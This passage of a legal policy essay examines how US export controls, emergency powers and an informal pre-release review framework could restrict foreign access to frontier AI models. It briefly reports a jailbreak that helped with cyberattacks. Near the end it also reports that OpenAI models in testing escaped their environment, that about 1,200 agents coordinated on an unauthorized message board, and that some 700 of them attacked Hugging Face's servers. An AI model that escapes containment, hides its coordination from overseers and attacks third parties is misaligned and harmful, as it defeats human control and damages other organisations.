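Lutnick's wording suggests that he went further and treated access itself as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the June 12 letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the country and the "release of the model" to foreign nationals. In the June 26 letter, as quoted by Axios, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to the listed organizations, although they were presumably getting access to a hosted model, not a copy of its weights.

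The policy argument for this view is strong. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that people abroad can use a hosted model's abilities while the technology stays at home, and that officials increasingly see such access as a strategic transfer in its own right. An intelligence service that wants to break into a network may care little whether it has the weights. Hosted access might even suit it better, because the provider pays for the chips and keeps improving the model.

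The legal argument is much weaker. A release under section 734.15 has to disclose technology or source code to a foreign person, and someone who prompts Fable 5 sees only its answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this definition of a release in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The Harvard Law Review essay quotes BIS's explanation that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough.

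The government could also point to section 734.19, BIS's rule on passwords and keys. If a company needs a license to export a program, it needs the same authorization to export a "software key" that lets a customer use it. A login for a hosted model also lets a customer use software, so on a literal reading Anthropic might need a license to issue one to a customer in Toronto. But the rule also covers renewing existing licenses and programs a company has already exported, so BIS was probably thinking of software on the customer's own machine. Reading it to cover every cloud account would contradict the 2014 opinion, which BIS left in place when it issued the current version of section 734.19 in December 2024.

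BIS could change its position on cloud access and amend its definition of an export accordingly, but it has not done either in public. A private letter to one company is a poor substitute, because every other cloud provider still relies on the old opinions.

### Copying a model through its answers

The department could also reply that customers can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of prompts and uses the answers to train another model. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the government will argue this risk makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way.

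The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the process is slow and difficult, and BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that answering a prompt likewise should not count as a release just because the answers could be used for distillation.

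This argument is good for the student in Boston but weaker for the customer in Toronto, because sending object code to Canada *is* an export and the exclusion does not help there. A better argument for Toronto is that Anthropic sends no code of any kind. Distillation also produces a different model, with its own weights, that imitates some of what the original does, and it does not recover the original weights.

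Concerns about distillation better support a narrower control. A single student's questions give a competitor very little, but a laboratory that sends millions of prompts to train a rival model may be acquiring something valuable. The government might argue that the answers, taken together, are information necessary to develop that rival. This version of the outputs theory could justify limits on customers who query a model systematically and on a huge scale, but not cutting off everyone who isn't an American citizen or green card holder. Anthropic had also taken some precautions. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, Fable 5 redirected queries about distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The known dispute in June was about a jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks, which has little to do with distillation.

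### Published models

Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, so neither a deemed-export rule nor an is-informed letter under section 744.22 applies to them. Under section 734.7, unclassified material counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough, as is offering it through a subscription that anyone can buy.

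This is why these controls largely don't apply to American open-weight models. Once a developer has posted the weights for anyone to download and pass on, a company in Paris or Shanghai can download them without asking BIS. But if the license forbids users to share the weights, the developer may not have published them in the sense of section 734.7, even if anyone can download them.

The exception applies only once the material is public, or in a few cases when the owner is preparing to publish it. A developer that plans to keep its weights secret cannot share them freely with foreign colleagues just because it might publish them one day. The outcome is less clear if the government introduces a license requirement shortly before a planned open release. The developer could argue that posting the weights takes them outside the EAR, but BIS could reply that posting unpublished technology where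 foreigners can download it is itself an export. Few companies would want to test that argument, because they could face criminal penalties if they lost.

BIS can also narrow the exception for published material. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. It might try to control the published weights of dangerous models too, but it would have to amend section 734.7 first.

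The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exception might help Anthropic too, because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful for the model itself. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5 and ask it questions, but nobody could obtain the weights or pass them on. The argument hardly applies to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. In effect, the law gives the government more power over a closed model that its developer can withdraw at any moment than over an equally capable one that anyone can download and modify.

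### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would close part of the gap. It would let BIS require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to decide that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would add remote access to the sections of ECRA that authorize controls and licenses, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

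The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December. Latham & Watkins reported in March that the legislation was before the Senate Banking Committee, and Mayer Brown still described it as pending on June 30.

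The sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate version mentions remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance. But the House bill is broad enough to cover a finished model too, if the model is an item subject to the EAR. It would cover both our student in Boston and the customer in Toronto, because both would be foreign persons using a model on a server somewhere else. The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules about which items, users and countries needed a license.

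Lawyers see the bill as evidence of a gap in current law. Rozenshtein thinks the House passed it because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to American cloud software, and Mayer Brown considers it a sign that BIS needs additional authority. McCormick said that under current law, BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains an AI model by using advanced chips remotely.

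This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's view in 2026 cannot determine what Congress meant when it enacted ECRA in 2018. McCormick was also talking about chips, not finished models. The bill is stronger evidence because it is consistent with what BIS had been telling cloud companies since 2009. BIS has also based its chip controls on where the chips go and what they are used for, so it has not had to claim that a remote user receives an export.

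### Three people and one model

Suppose the June 12 requirement is in force and the model runs on servers in Virginia. A French engineer on a work visa handles its weights in San Francisco. A Brazilian student on a student visa sends it prompts from Boston, and a Canadian customer does the same from Toronto. The table shows in which of these cases the developer would need a license under each theory, assuming the letter is otherwise valid.

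| Person | If the weights are technology | If some answers are technology | If access is a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in San Francisco | License needed | Only for answers containing controlled information | License needed |
| Student in Boston | No license needed | Only for answers containing controlled information | License needed |
| Customer in Toronto | No license needed | Only for answers containing controlled information | License needed |

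The government's case is strongest for the engineer's access. If weights are technology, giving her a copy is a deemed export to France. The 2011 opinion would not help the company, because it concerned data belonging to a cloud company's customers, and these weights are her employer's technology. The company could let her work on systems where the weights stay encrypted and she has no key, since BIS does not regard access to properly encrypted technology as a release. That might work for someone who maintains servers, but probably not for a researcher who needs to study or retrain the model.

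The student receives only the model's answers, so to require a license for his ordinary use, the government would have to show that prompting a model reveals its technology or source code. BIS's 2016 explanation of "release" suggests that it does not. Help with his chemistry homework almost certainly would not be a deemed export, but if he got the model to write controlled instructions for a cyberattack, that answer could be a deemed export to Brazil.

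The deemed-export rule does not apply to the Toronto customer, because she is not in the United States. The government would have to show that Anthropic transmitted an item to Canada. The weights stayed in Virginia, and under the 2014 opinion, using software on an American server does not export the software. The model's answers to her did cross the border, so any that contained controlled technology could need a license, even if she were an American citizen.

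## What other American laws could restrict foreign access?

Instead of sending a private letter to one company, BIS can add models to its public control list, where a license requirement applies to every exporter. The President can also declare a national emergency and restrict dealings with foreigners. Only the emergency powers clearly cover services such as hosted access, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them.

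### Listing the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the agency's only attempt to control model weights. Its entry 4E091 covered the weights, or learned values, of any closed model whose training took 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting the training data did not.

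BIS used training compute to estimate a model's capability because more compute generally produces a more capable model, though it conceded that better measures might emerge. It set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little.

The officials who wrote the rule were mainly worried about losing control of a model's weights. Someone who has them can more easily remove the model's safeguards, and after a leak the government could hardly stop further copies. The officials therefore required a license to send the weights anywhere in the world, and would have presumed refusal for most countries.

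The exceptions favored allies. BIS named 18 countries and territories, including Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in one of them could receive weights without a license if it met certain security requirements. Its offices elsewhere could too, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. For example, a French bank's office in Brazil could have qualified, but an Indian company's subsidiary in Paris would have needed a license.

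BIS similarly waived the deemed-export requirement for anyone working for a company based in the United States or one of the 18 countries, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco could have handled the weights without a license under this entry. Lutnick's first letter in June 2026, by contrast, made each engineer's nationality decisive.

Open-weight models were exempt, even after a limited amount of further training. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would have a reason to steal weights when better ones were free to download. As BIS described it, the comparison included foreign models, so a Chinese developer could have loosened American controls by publishing a better model.

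### Weights made abroad

The entry also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. BIS extended its authority to closed models above the threshold if the developer had trained them abroad on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. Few foreign developers could have counted on their models falling outside the rule, because BIS believed that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips and found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with American technology.

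A French developer that trained a large closed model in Paris on such chips, for example, could have sent the weights to its own office in São Paulo under the allied exception if the office was secure enough. To send them to an unrelated company in India, it would have had to apply to BIS, which would have presumed refusal. The American claim would have been based on the chips, since the developer and its staff were French and its servers were in France.

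The rule also dealt with cloud companies that train models for others. An American subsidiary of a foreign group is not a foreign person under the EAR, so an American cloud company could give it a finished model without exporting anything, and the subsidiary might then pass the weights to its parent. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes new guidance under which American cloud companies were to treat this arrangement as a warning sign. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* goes further, reading the rule as effectively restricting some cloud services for Chinese companies, because the rule presumed that training a model for them would lead to an unauthorized export of the weights.

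### Why a listing does not reach ordinary users

None of this affected people who only used a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the rule "imposes no new restrictions" on access through applications and programming interfaces, which customers use to reach hosted models. BIS wanted to keep the weights in safe places so that the rest of the world could go on using American models remotely.

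Entry 4E091 would therefore not have restricted any of the three people in the earlier example, because the French engineer in San Francisco works for an American company and neither the student in Boston nor the customer in Toronto receives the weights. The June letter was aimed at all three. In 2025 officials regarded hosted access as the safe way to share a powerful model, but 17 months later Lutnick treated it as something to stop. A jailbreak helps explain the change, since it can defeat a model's safeguards without access to the weights.

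The department seems unlikely to have been able to avoid the argument over the word "export" just by classifying the models on the control list, although Harvard Law Review's essay suggests that it could have in principle. Even if BIS listed Fable 5 by name, lawyers would still disagree about whether answering a prompt from Toronto exports it, so BIS would also have to change its definition of an export.

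A listing would, however, solve other problems with the June letter. BIS based the worldwide requirement in 4E091 on "regional stability", one of its standard reasons for controlling an item, so it did not have to connect every customer with Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The requirement would also have applied to every developer above the threshold. BIS can list an item quickly. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented, although companies had four months to comply.

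### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The department had "announced" a rescission in one version of the announcement and "initiated" one in the other.

The difference mattered because the department could repeal a published rule only by publishing another, and it did not do so for 18 months. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said the gap was creating "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty". Some companies had heard that they could still use the new license exceptions in the rule the department was promising to repeal.

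Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look into the announcement. In its May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until the department finishes repealing it. The department had also told GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

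The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to pursue a violation and a later administration might take a different view. A developer that had sent the weights of a large closed model abroad since May 2025 could have argued that it relied on the department's own announcement, which would have been a good but not certain defense.

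Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Several people who wrote about the letter missed this. The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. In late June, Reddie more accurately described the entry as "currently not enforced".

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two of the most capable closed models of 2026 and probably met the entry's conditions. If they did, American law already required, on paper, a license to send their weights to much of the world. Lutnick did not mention this. Citing the entry would have been embarrassing, because his department had called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It would also have helped little, because the entry exempted Anthropic's employees and did not apply to its customers.

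BIS's preparatory work might have helped him more than the entry itself. BIS had spent a year studying AI controls with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, and then asked for public comments. Section 4817, one of the two powers he did cite, requires a similar process before the government imposes an interim control. A lawyer for the department could have argued that officials had at least partly completed that process. But they had studied the risk of weights spreading abroad and expressly left hosted access uncontrolled.

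The Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the entry on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote use of advanced chips. Some of the AI Diffusion Rule's chip provisions survived, according to Morrison Foerster. No list entry now specifically covers model weights, so the government would need a new listing or another letter to control them.

### A temporary listing

Category 0Y521 lets BIS control an item before deciding where it permanently belongs on the list. A listing there, as Mayer Brown suggested, would apply to every developer of a covered model.

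That would have addressed one complaint about the June letter, that Anthropic faced a requirement its competitors did not. But BIS would first have to decide what to measure, and the dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard that is. An entry based on training would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike. One based on how well safeguards work would need an agreed test, which did not exist in June.

A temporary listing, like a permanent one, would not make hosted access an export. It would work best for weights. For example, BIS could use it to stop developers from copying a new kind of model to foreign data centers while it wrote a permanent rule.

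### Emergency powers and sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions under this law.

The government could restrict access under IEEPA without having to prove an export, because the law covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain "cloud-based services", according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A sanctions order could forbid American companies to provide hosted models to particular foreign customers, even if the weights stayed in the United States.

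OFAC's authority to restrict a cloud service under IEEPA does not show that the Commerce Department's BIS can do the same under ECRA. OFAC relies on its interpretation of the word "transaction" in IEEPA, whereas ECRA centers on exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

Sanctions would have addressed the government's stated concern about military intelligence fairly well. OFAC could have named the Russian or Chinese organizations concerned, and Anthropic could have checked its customers against that list far more easily than it could establish everyone's nationality. A spy using a false name would still have got through, but British hospitals would have kept their access. However, OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so an administration that wants to act privately against one company within hours would find IEEPA sanctions less convenient.

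Using IEEPA against all foreigners would be much riskier. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the major questions doctrine was central to that decision. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic and political importance. Sanctions on named organizations are less vulnerable to the ruling because they are a familiar use of the statute. But a President who used IEEPA to cut off all foreign access to a leading American product would invite the same objection.

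### The Berman Amendment

IEEPA also contains an exemption, the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using the statute to control "informational materials", so foreigners can receive American books and films without a sanctions license. The same exemption limits section 4817.

The case for applying it to hosted models is that the customer in Toronto receives text from Fable 5, and text that explains a contract or summarizes a medical study conveys information whether a person or a machine wrote it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made a similar argument in a lawsuit on June 23.

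The government has a good argument that the exemption in OFAC's rules doesn't cover a model's answers. The Harvard essay describes it as an exemption for *preexisting* informational materials, and an answer does not exist until the customer asks for it. On that reading, Anthropic is selling a service that produces documents to order, rather than selling documents. An accountant's report is also text, but few people would call a ban on accounting services a ban on information. The argument is weaker when a customer asks for something Anthropic has already published, such as a user manual, but customers can get that without Fable 5.

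The timing argument may favor a model's weights over its answers, because the weights exist before anyone asks for them and the developer can publish them much as a publisher issues a book. But people cannot read weights, and it is unclear whether the law would treat them as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). Vagle recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. Even a firm answer on free speech would not settle what counts as informational material, because the Berman Amendment is a statute and could protect more than the Constitution does.

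The Harvard essay concludes that IEEPA would be an even weaker basis for the June restrictions than the EAR. That is probably right for a ban on all foreigners. But IEEPA looks stronger than the essay suggests for a public order against named military or intelligence organizations, because the government could avoid the dispute over exports and would only have to overcome the Berman Amendment.

Reddie mentions that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and military know-how, might also be relevant. They would fit Fable 5 poorly because it was a general-purpose product that hospitals and law firms were using. They would be better suited to a model built for the armed forces.

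### Supply chain powers

Executive Order 13873 uses IEEPA for a different purpose. It declares a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology and services. The President and the agencies carrying out the order can use it to keep risky foreign technology out of American networks. It would be an obvious law to consider if an American power company wanted to run its control room on a Chinese model.

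The administration could try to apply the order to exports. It could argue that a Russian intelligence officer who uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in an American power grid is exploiting weaknesses in American technology. But according to the Harvard essay, the order was designed for imports, and a French customer who buys access to Claude is not supplying anything to the United States. Agencies must also determine whether "particular countries or persons are foreign adversaries". They could plausibly make that finding for Russia, but not for France, Canada and every other country that the June letter covered. The Berman Amendment would also apply, since the order rests on IEEPA.

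The government has already applied another supply chain power to Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how its models could be used, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using those models could no longer do business with the department. This pressured American contractors to stop using Claude but did not bar Anthropic from serving foreign customers.

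### The options compared

| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Does it reach hosted access? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list entry, such as 4E091 | BIS publishes a technical description of the item | Every exporter, and under 4E091 some foreign developers using chips subject to American rules | No, unless the law on what counts as an export also changes | Leaves ordinary users untouched |
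| Temporary listing under 0Y521 | BIS identifies features that worry it and publishes them | Every exporter of a model with those features | No, for the same reason | Officials must first agree on what to measure |
| IEEPA sanctions | The President declares an emergency over a foreign threat | American companies dealing with the sanctioned people, organizations or countries | Yes, at least for some cloud services | The Berman Amendment, and doubts about any worldwide ban |
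| Executive Order 13873 | Officials find that a foreign adversary's involvement in technology creates a risk | Companies that buy or use the technology in the United States | Mainly for foreign services coming in | Designed for imports, and only against adversaries |

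## Can a government restrict access without a binding order?

A government can restrict access by asking, as long as the developer agrees. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models for only a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked it to. OpenAI kept the models from everyone else for about two weeks. Because OpenAI agreed, the administration didn't have to show that hosted access is an export or find a way around the Berman Amendment.

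### Executive Order 14409

President Trump laid the groundwork for such requests on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary review.

The test measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify. An analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check.

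Under the voluntary review, which officials call the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model before the public does, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

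The 30 days were a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. But the 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have a model to themselves, and ordinary customers have to wait through that stage too.

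The section on these reviews does not mention nationality. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, so he was probably thinking mainly of American partners. A French company that runs a power plant in Texas might still qualify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any allied government would count as a trusted partner, and the European Union declined to comment. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments as an unresolved issue.

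Trump stated in section 3(c) that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. However, section 5(a) preserves every power agencies already have by law. A developer breaks no rule by staying out of the framework, but BIS can still send it an is-informed letter if the conditions in the export rules are met.

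### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The administration had not finished the framework when it approached OpenAI in June, so there was no agreed procedure for the request. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It said that, at the officials' request, it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", and that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner.

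It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI's wording suggests only that it gave the government a list of names, while the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. If officials could remove names from the list, they were deciding who could buy a commercial product. The selection criteria have not been published, according to Tech Policy Press.

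OpenAI's explanation applied to everyone outside the preview, not just foreigners. But Dean Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), described the recipients as a small set of US companies. A bank in Paris and a bank in Ohio that both missed the preview equally lacked access, but if Ball is right, only the Ohio bank could have been included. In that case, the administration could exclude foreign companies without mentioning them.

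The limit ended in July. The Center for American Progress quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had said in June that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach more customers. It was right about cooperating, since the wait was short.

The request also did less damage than the order to Anthropic. Customers had to wait for GPT-5.6 but had not yet built anything on it, whereas companies using Fable 5 lost a working product overnight. A foreign company that depends on American models can cope with a delayed launch much more easily than a withdrawal, but it cannot predict either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 later in the year, foreign customers still had no published rule for judging whether the government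 might ask for another limited launch.

### What is known of the framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but declined to say what was in it. The order makes the NSA's threshold secret, but not the framework. The official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that even if something is unclassified, the administration need not "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

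The next day, officials showed the final text to selected companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so those companies have had to rely largely on memory, Axios reported in September. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

By their account, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source summed up the definition for Axios as "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies take part in each review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

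Axios reports that employees' access would also be limited during the review, but does not specify whether this means the government's employees or the developer's. If it means the developer's, a limit based on citizenship rather than job role would treat foreign engineers differently from their colleagues and bring back the problem that Anthropic had in June.

The framework exempts open-weight models and expressly leaves them unrestricted after release. A foreign company worried about delays can therefore run an American or Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. Chinese developers have no reason to take part in the framework. According to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and China does not care about that.

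Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, has tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that without the rules, nobody can tell whether some companies or countries get special access through favoritism. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots showing that the first 132 pages the government handed over were almost entirely blacked out.

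On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". One of the exemptions the government claimed for it covers classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Another mainly protects the government's internal discussions and privileged advice, yet officials had already shown the framework to the companies. The government may have a stronger case for withholding particular passages, but it has applied the exemptions to all seven pages.

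The secrecy gives an advantage to the companies that took part in the discussions. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) that they feared rules shaped by a handful of dominant firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published. Foreign customers have even less access to the information, because they depend on what their American supplier remembers and is willing to share.

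### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics with quite different politics call the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Ball said so when Trump signed the order, and he thought the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the AI policy publication *Transformer* goes further, calling the June order the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

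A license is ordinarily permission to do something that would be illegal without it. By that definition the framework is not a licensing system, because OpenAI would have broken no known law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The framework also lacks other features of an export license from BIS.

| | Export license from BIS | Review under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer apply? | Yes, if the export rules require a license | No |
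| What are the criteria? | Mostly public, except in private letters | A classified threshold and an unpublished text |
| How long can it take? | 90 days to decide or refer upward, with some exceptions | Up to 30 days for the government, with no limit in the order on the partner stage |
| Does a refused company get reasons? | Yes, as far as national security allows | The order does not require any |
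| Can it appeal? | Yes, within 45 days | The order creates no appeal |
| What if it goes ahead anyway? | Criminal and civil penalties | No penalty in the order, but BIS keeps its other powers |

A developer has more freedom under the framework than under a licensing law, but if officials ask it to wait, it has no decision to appeal.

The critics are right that OpenAI acted as if it needed permission to release GPT-5.6. It changed its plans because officials asked, and it launched broadly after they agreed. But the critics' evidence comes from two companies in a single summer, before the framework existed, so it doesn't show that every new American model now needs approval.

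Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully make the system compulsory by requiring permits unless a statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The administration therefore has a good legal reason to keep its requests informal.

### Why companies say yes

After Anthropic refused to take down Fable 5, it received a binding letter the same afternoon. The Center for American Progress calls the use of export controls an implicit threat to all future frontier models and considers it certain that OpenAI took note. That is very plausible, but it is an inference from the timing, and the Center does not point to any official who threatened OpenAI.

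The threat works even if the June letter was unlawful. A developer that expects to win in court may still lose weeks of sales while it waits and competitors keep releasing models. Protect Democracy's lawyers add that two leading companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a lot to lose from a sudden order against its main product.

The government can also hurt an AI company in other ways, as it did in March when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge has since found this and other government actions against the company "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling should make officials more careful about retaliating, but it came at the end of August, more than five months later, and few developers would choose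 to wait that long.

### The case for asking

Defenders of informal requests can point out that OpenAI had a choice, and that Anthropic, given the same choice, left Fable 5 online. Some cooperation began without any visible threat. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine models before release since 2024. Developers also have their own reasons to accept a short delay. They do not want to be responsible for a major cyberattack, and government testers may find a flaw they missed.

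Speed is the better argument for informal requests. AI developers release new models every few weeks or months, and a public rule can take longer than that to write. A government can have an informal request in place within a day and withdraw it as soon as the problem is fixed. Some critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Tech Policy Press considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle.

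In July, OpenAI models still in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside investigation, cited in Protect Democracy's complaint, found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

That incident supports acting quickly, but not through this framework. The models caused the damage before they were released, while officials have asked developers to submit models that are almost ready for public release. Axios found that the framework also has no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

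The need for speed doesn't explain the secrecy either. Officials could ask a developer to wait today and publish their reasons next week, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Foreign customers would then know whether the delay was about a flaw in the model or about who was using it. According to Spencer Fane, five senators sought a similar explanation on August 3. They asked the administration which standards determine that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

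### Proposals to replace requests with law

The proposals differ over who should decide and how much the government would have to prove. Anthropic drafted the one that would limit the government most, a confidential bill that Politico published on October 16. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because a judge would decide, the losing side could presumably appeal.

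The June order would probably have failed that test, because the government published no evidence that a catastrophe was near. But the standard might also block an order against a dangerous model when officials have strong suspicions and need a few days to confirm them. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also had reason to be wary of a proposal from Anthropic, which would be one of the first companies the law restrained. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

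The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, including an open-weight one. The government would have to disclose any restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. This suits an emergency better than Anthropic's bill because the government would not have to persuade a judge before the restriction starts. However, the Center does not propose a standard of proof, so a court would have little basis for judging the President's decision. The Center regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

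According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. OpenAI's own proposal calls for public accountability and independent oversight. CAISI would be a more open evaluator than the NSA because it is a civilian body and not all of its tests need to be secret. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, so Congress would have to protect its findings from the Secretary to keep them independent.

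Ball and Kevin Frazier have argued for a voluntary version, in which developers share models that have new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute likes this idea because it needs no new law. The institute warns that any compulsory checkpoint will eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The present framework, which is voluntary on paper, could become one too. To keep a voluntary system voluntary, Congress or the courts would have to limit what officials can do to a company that declines.

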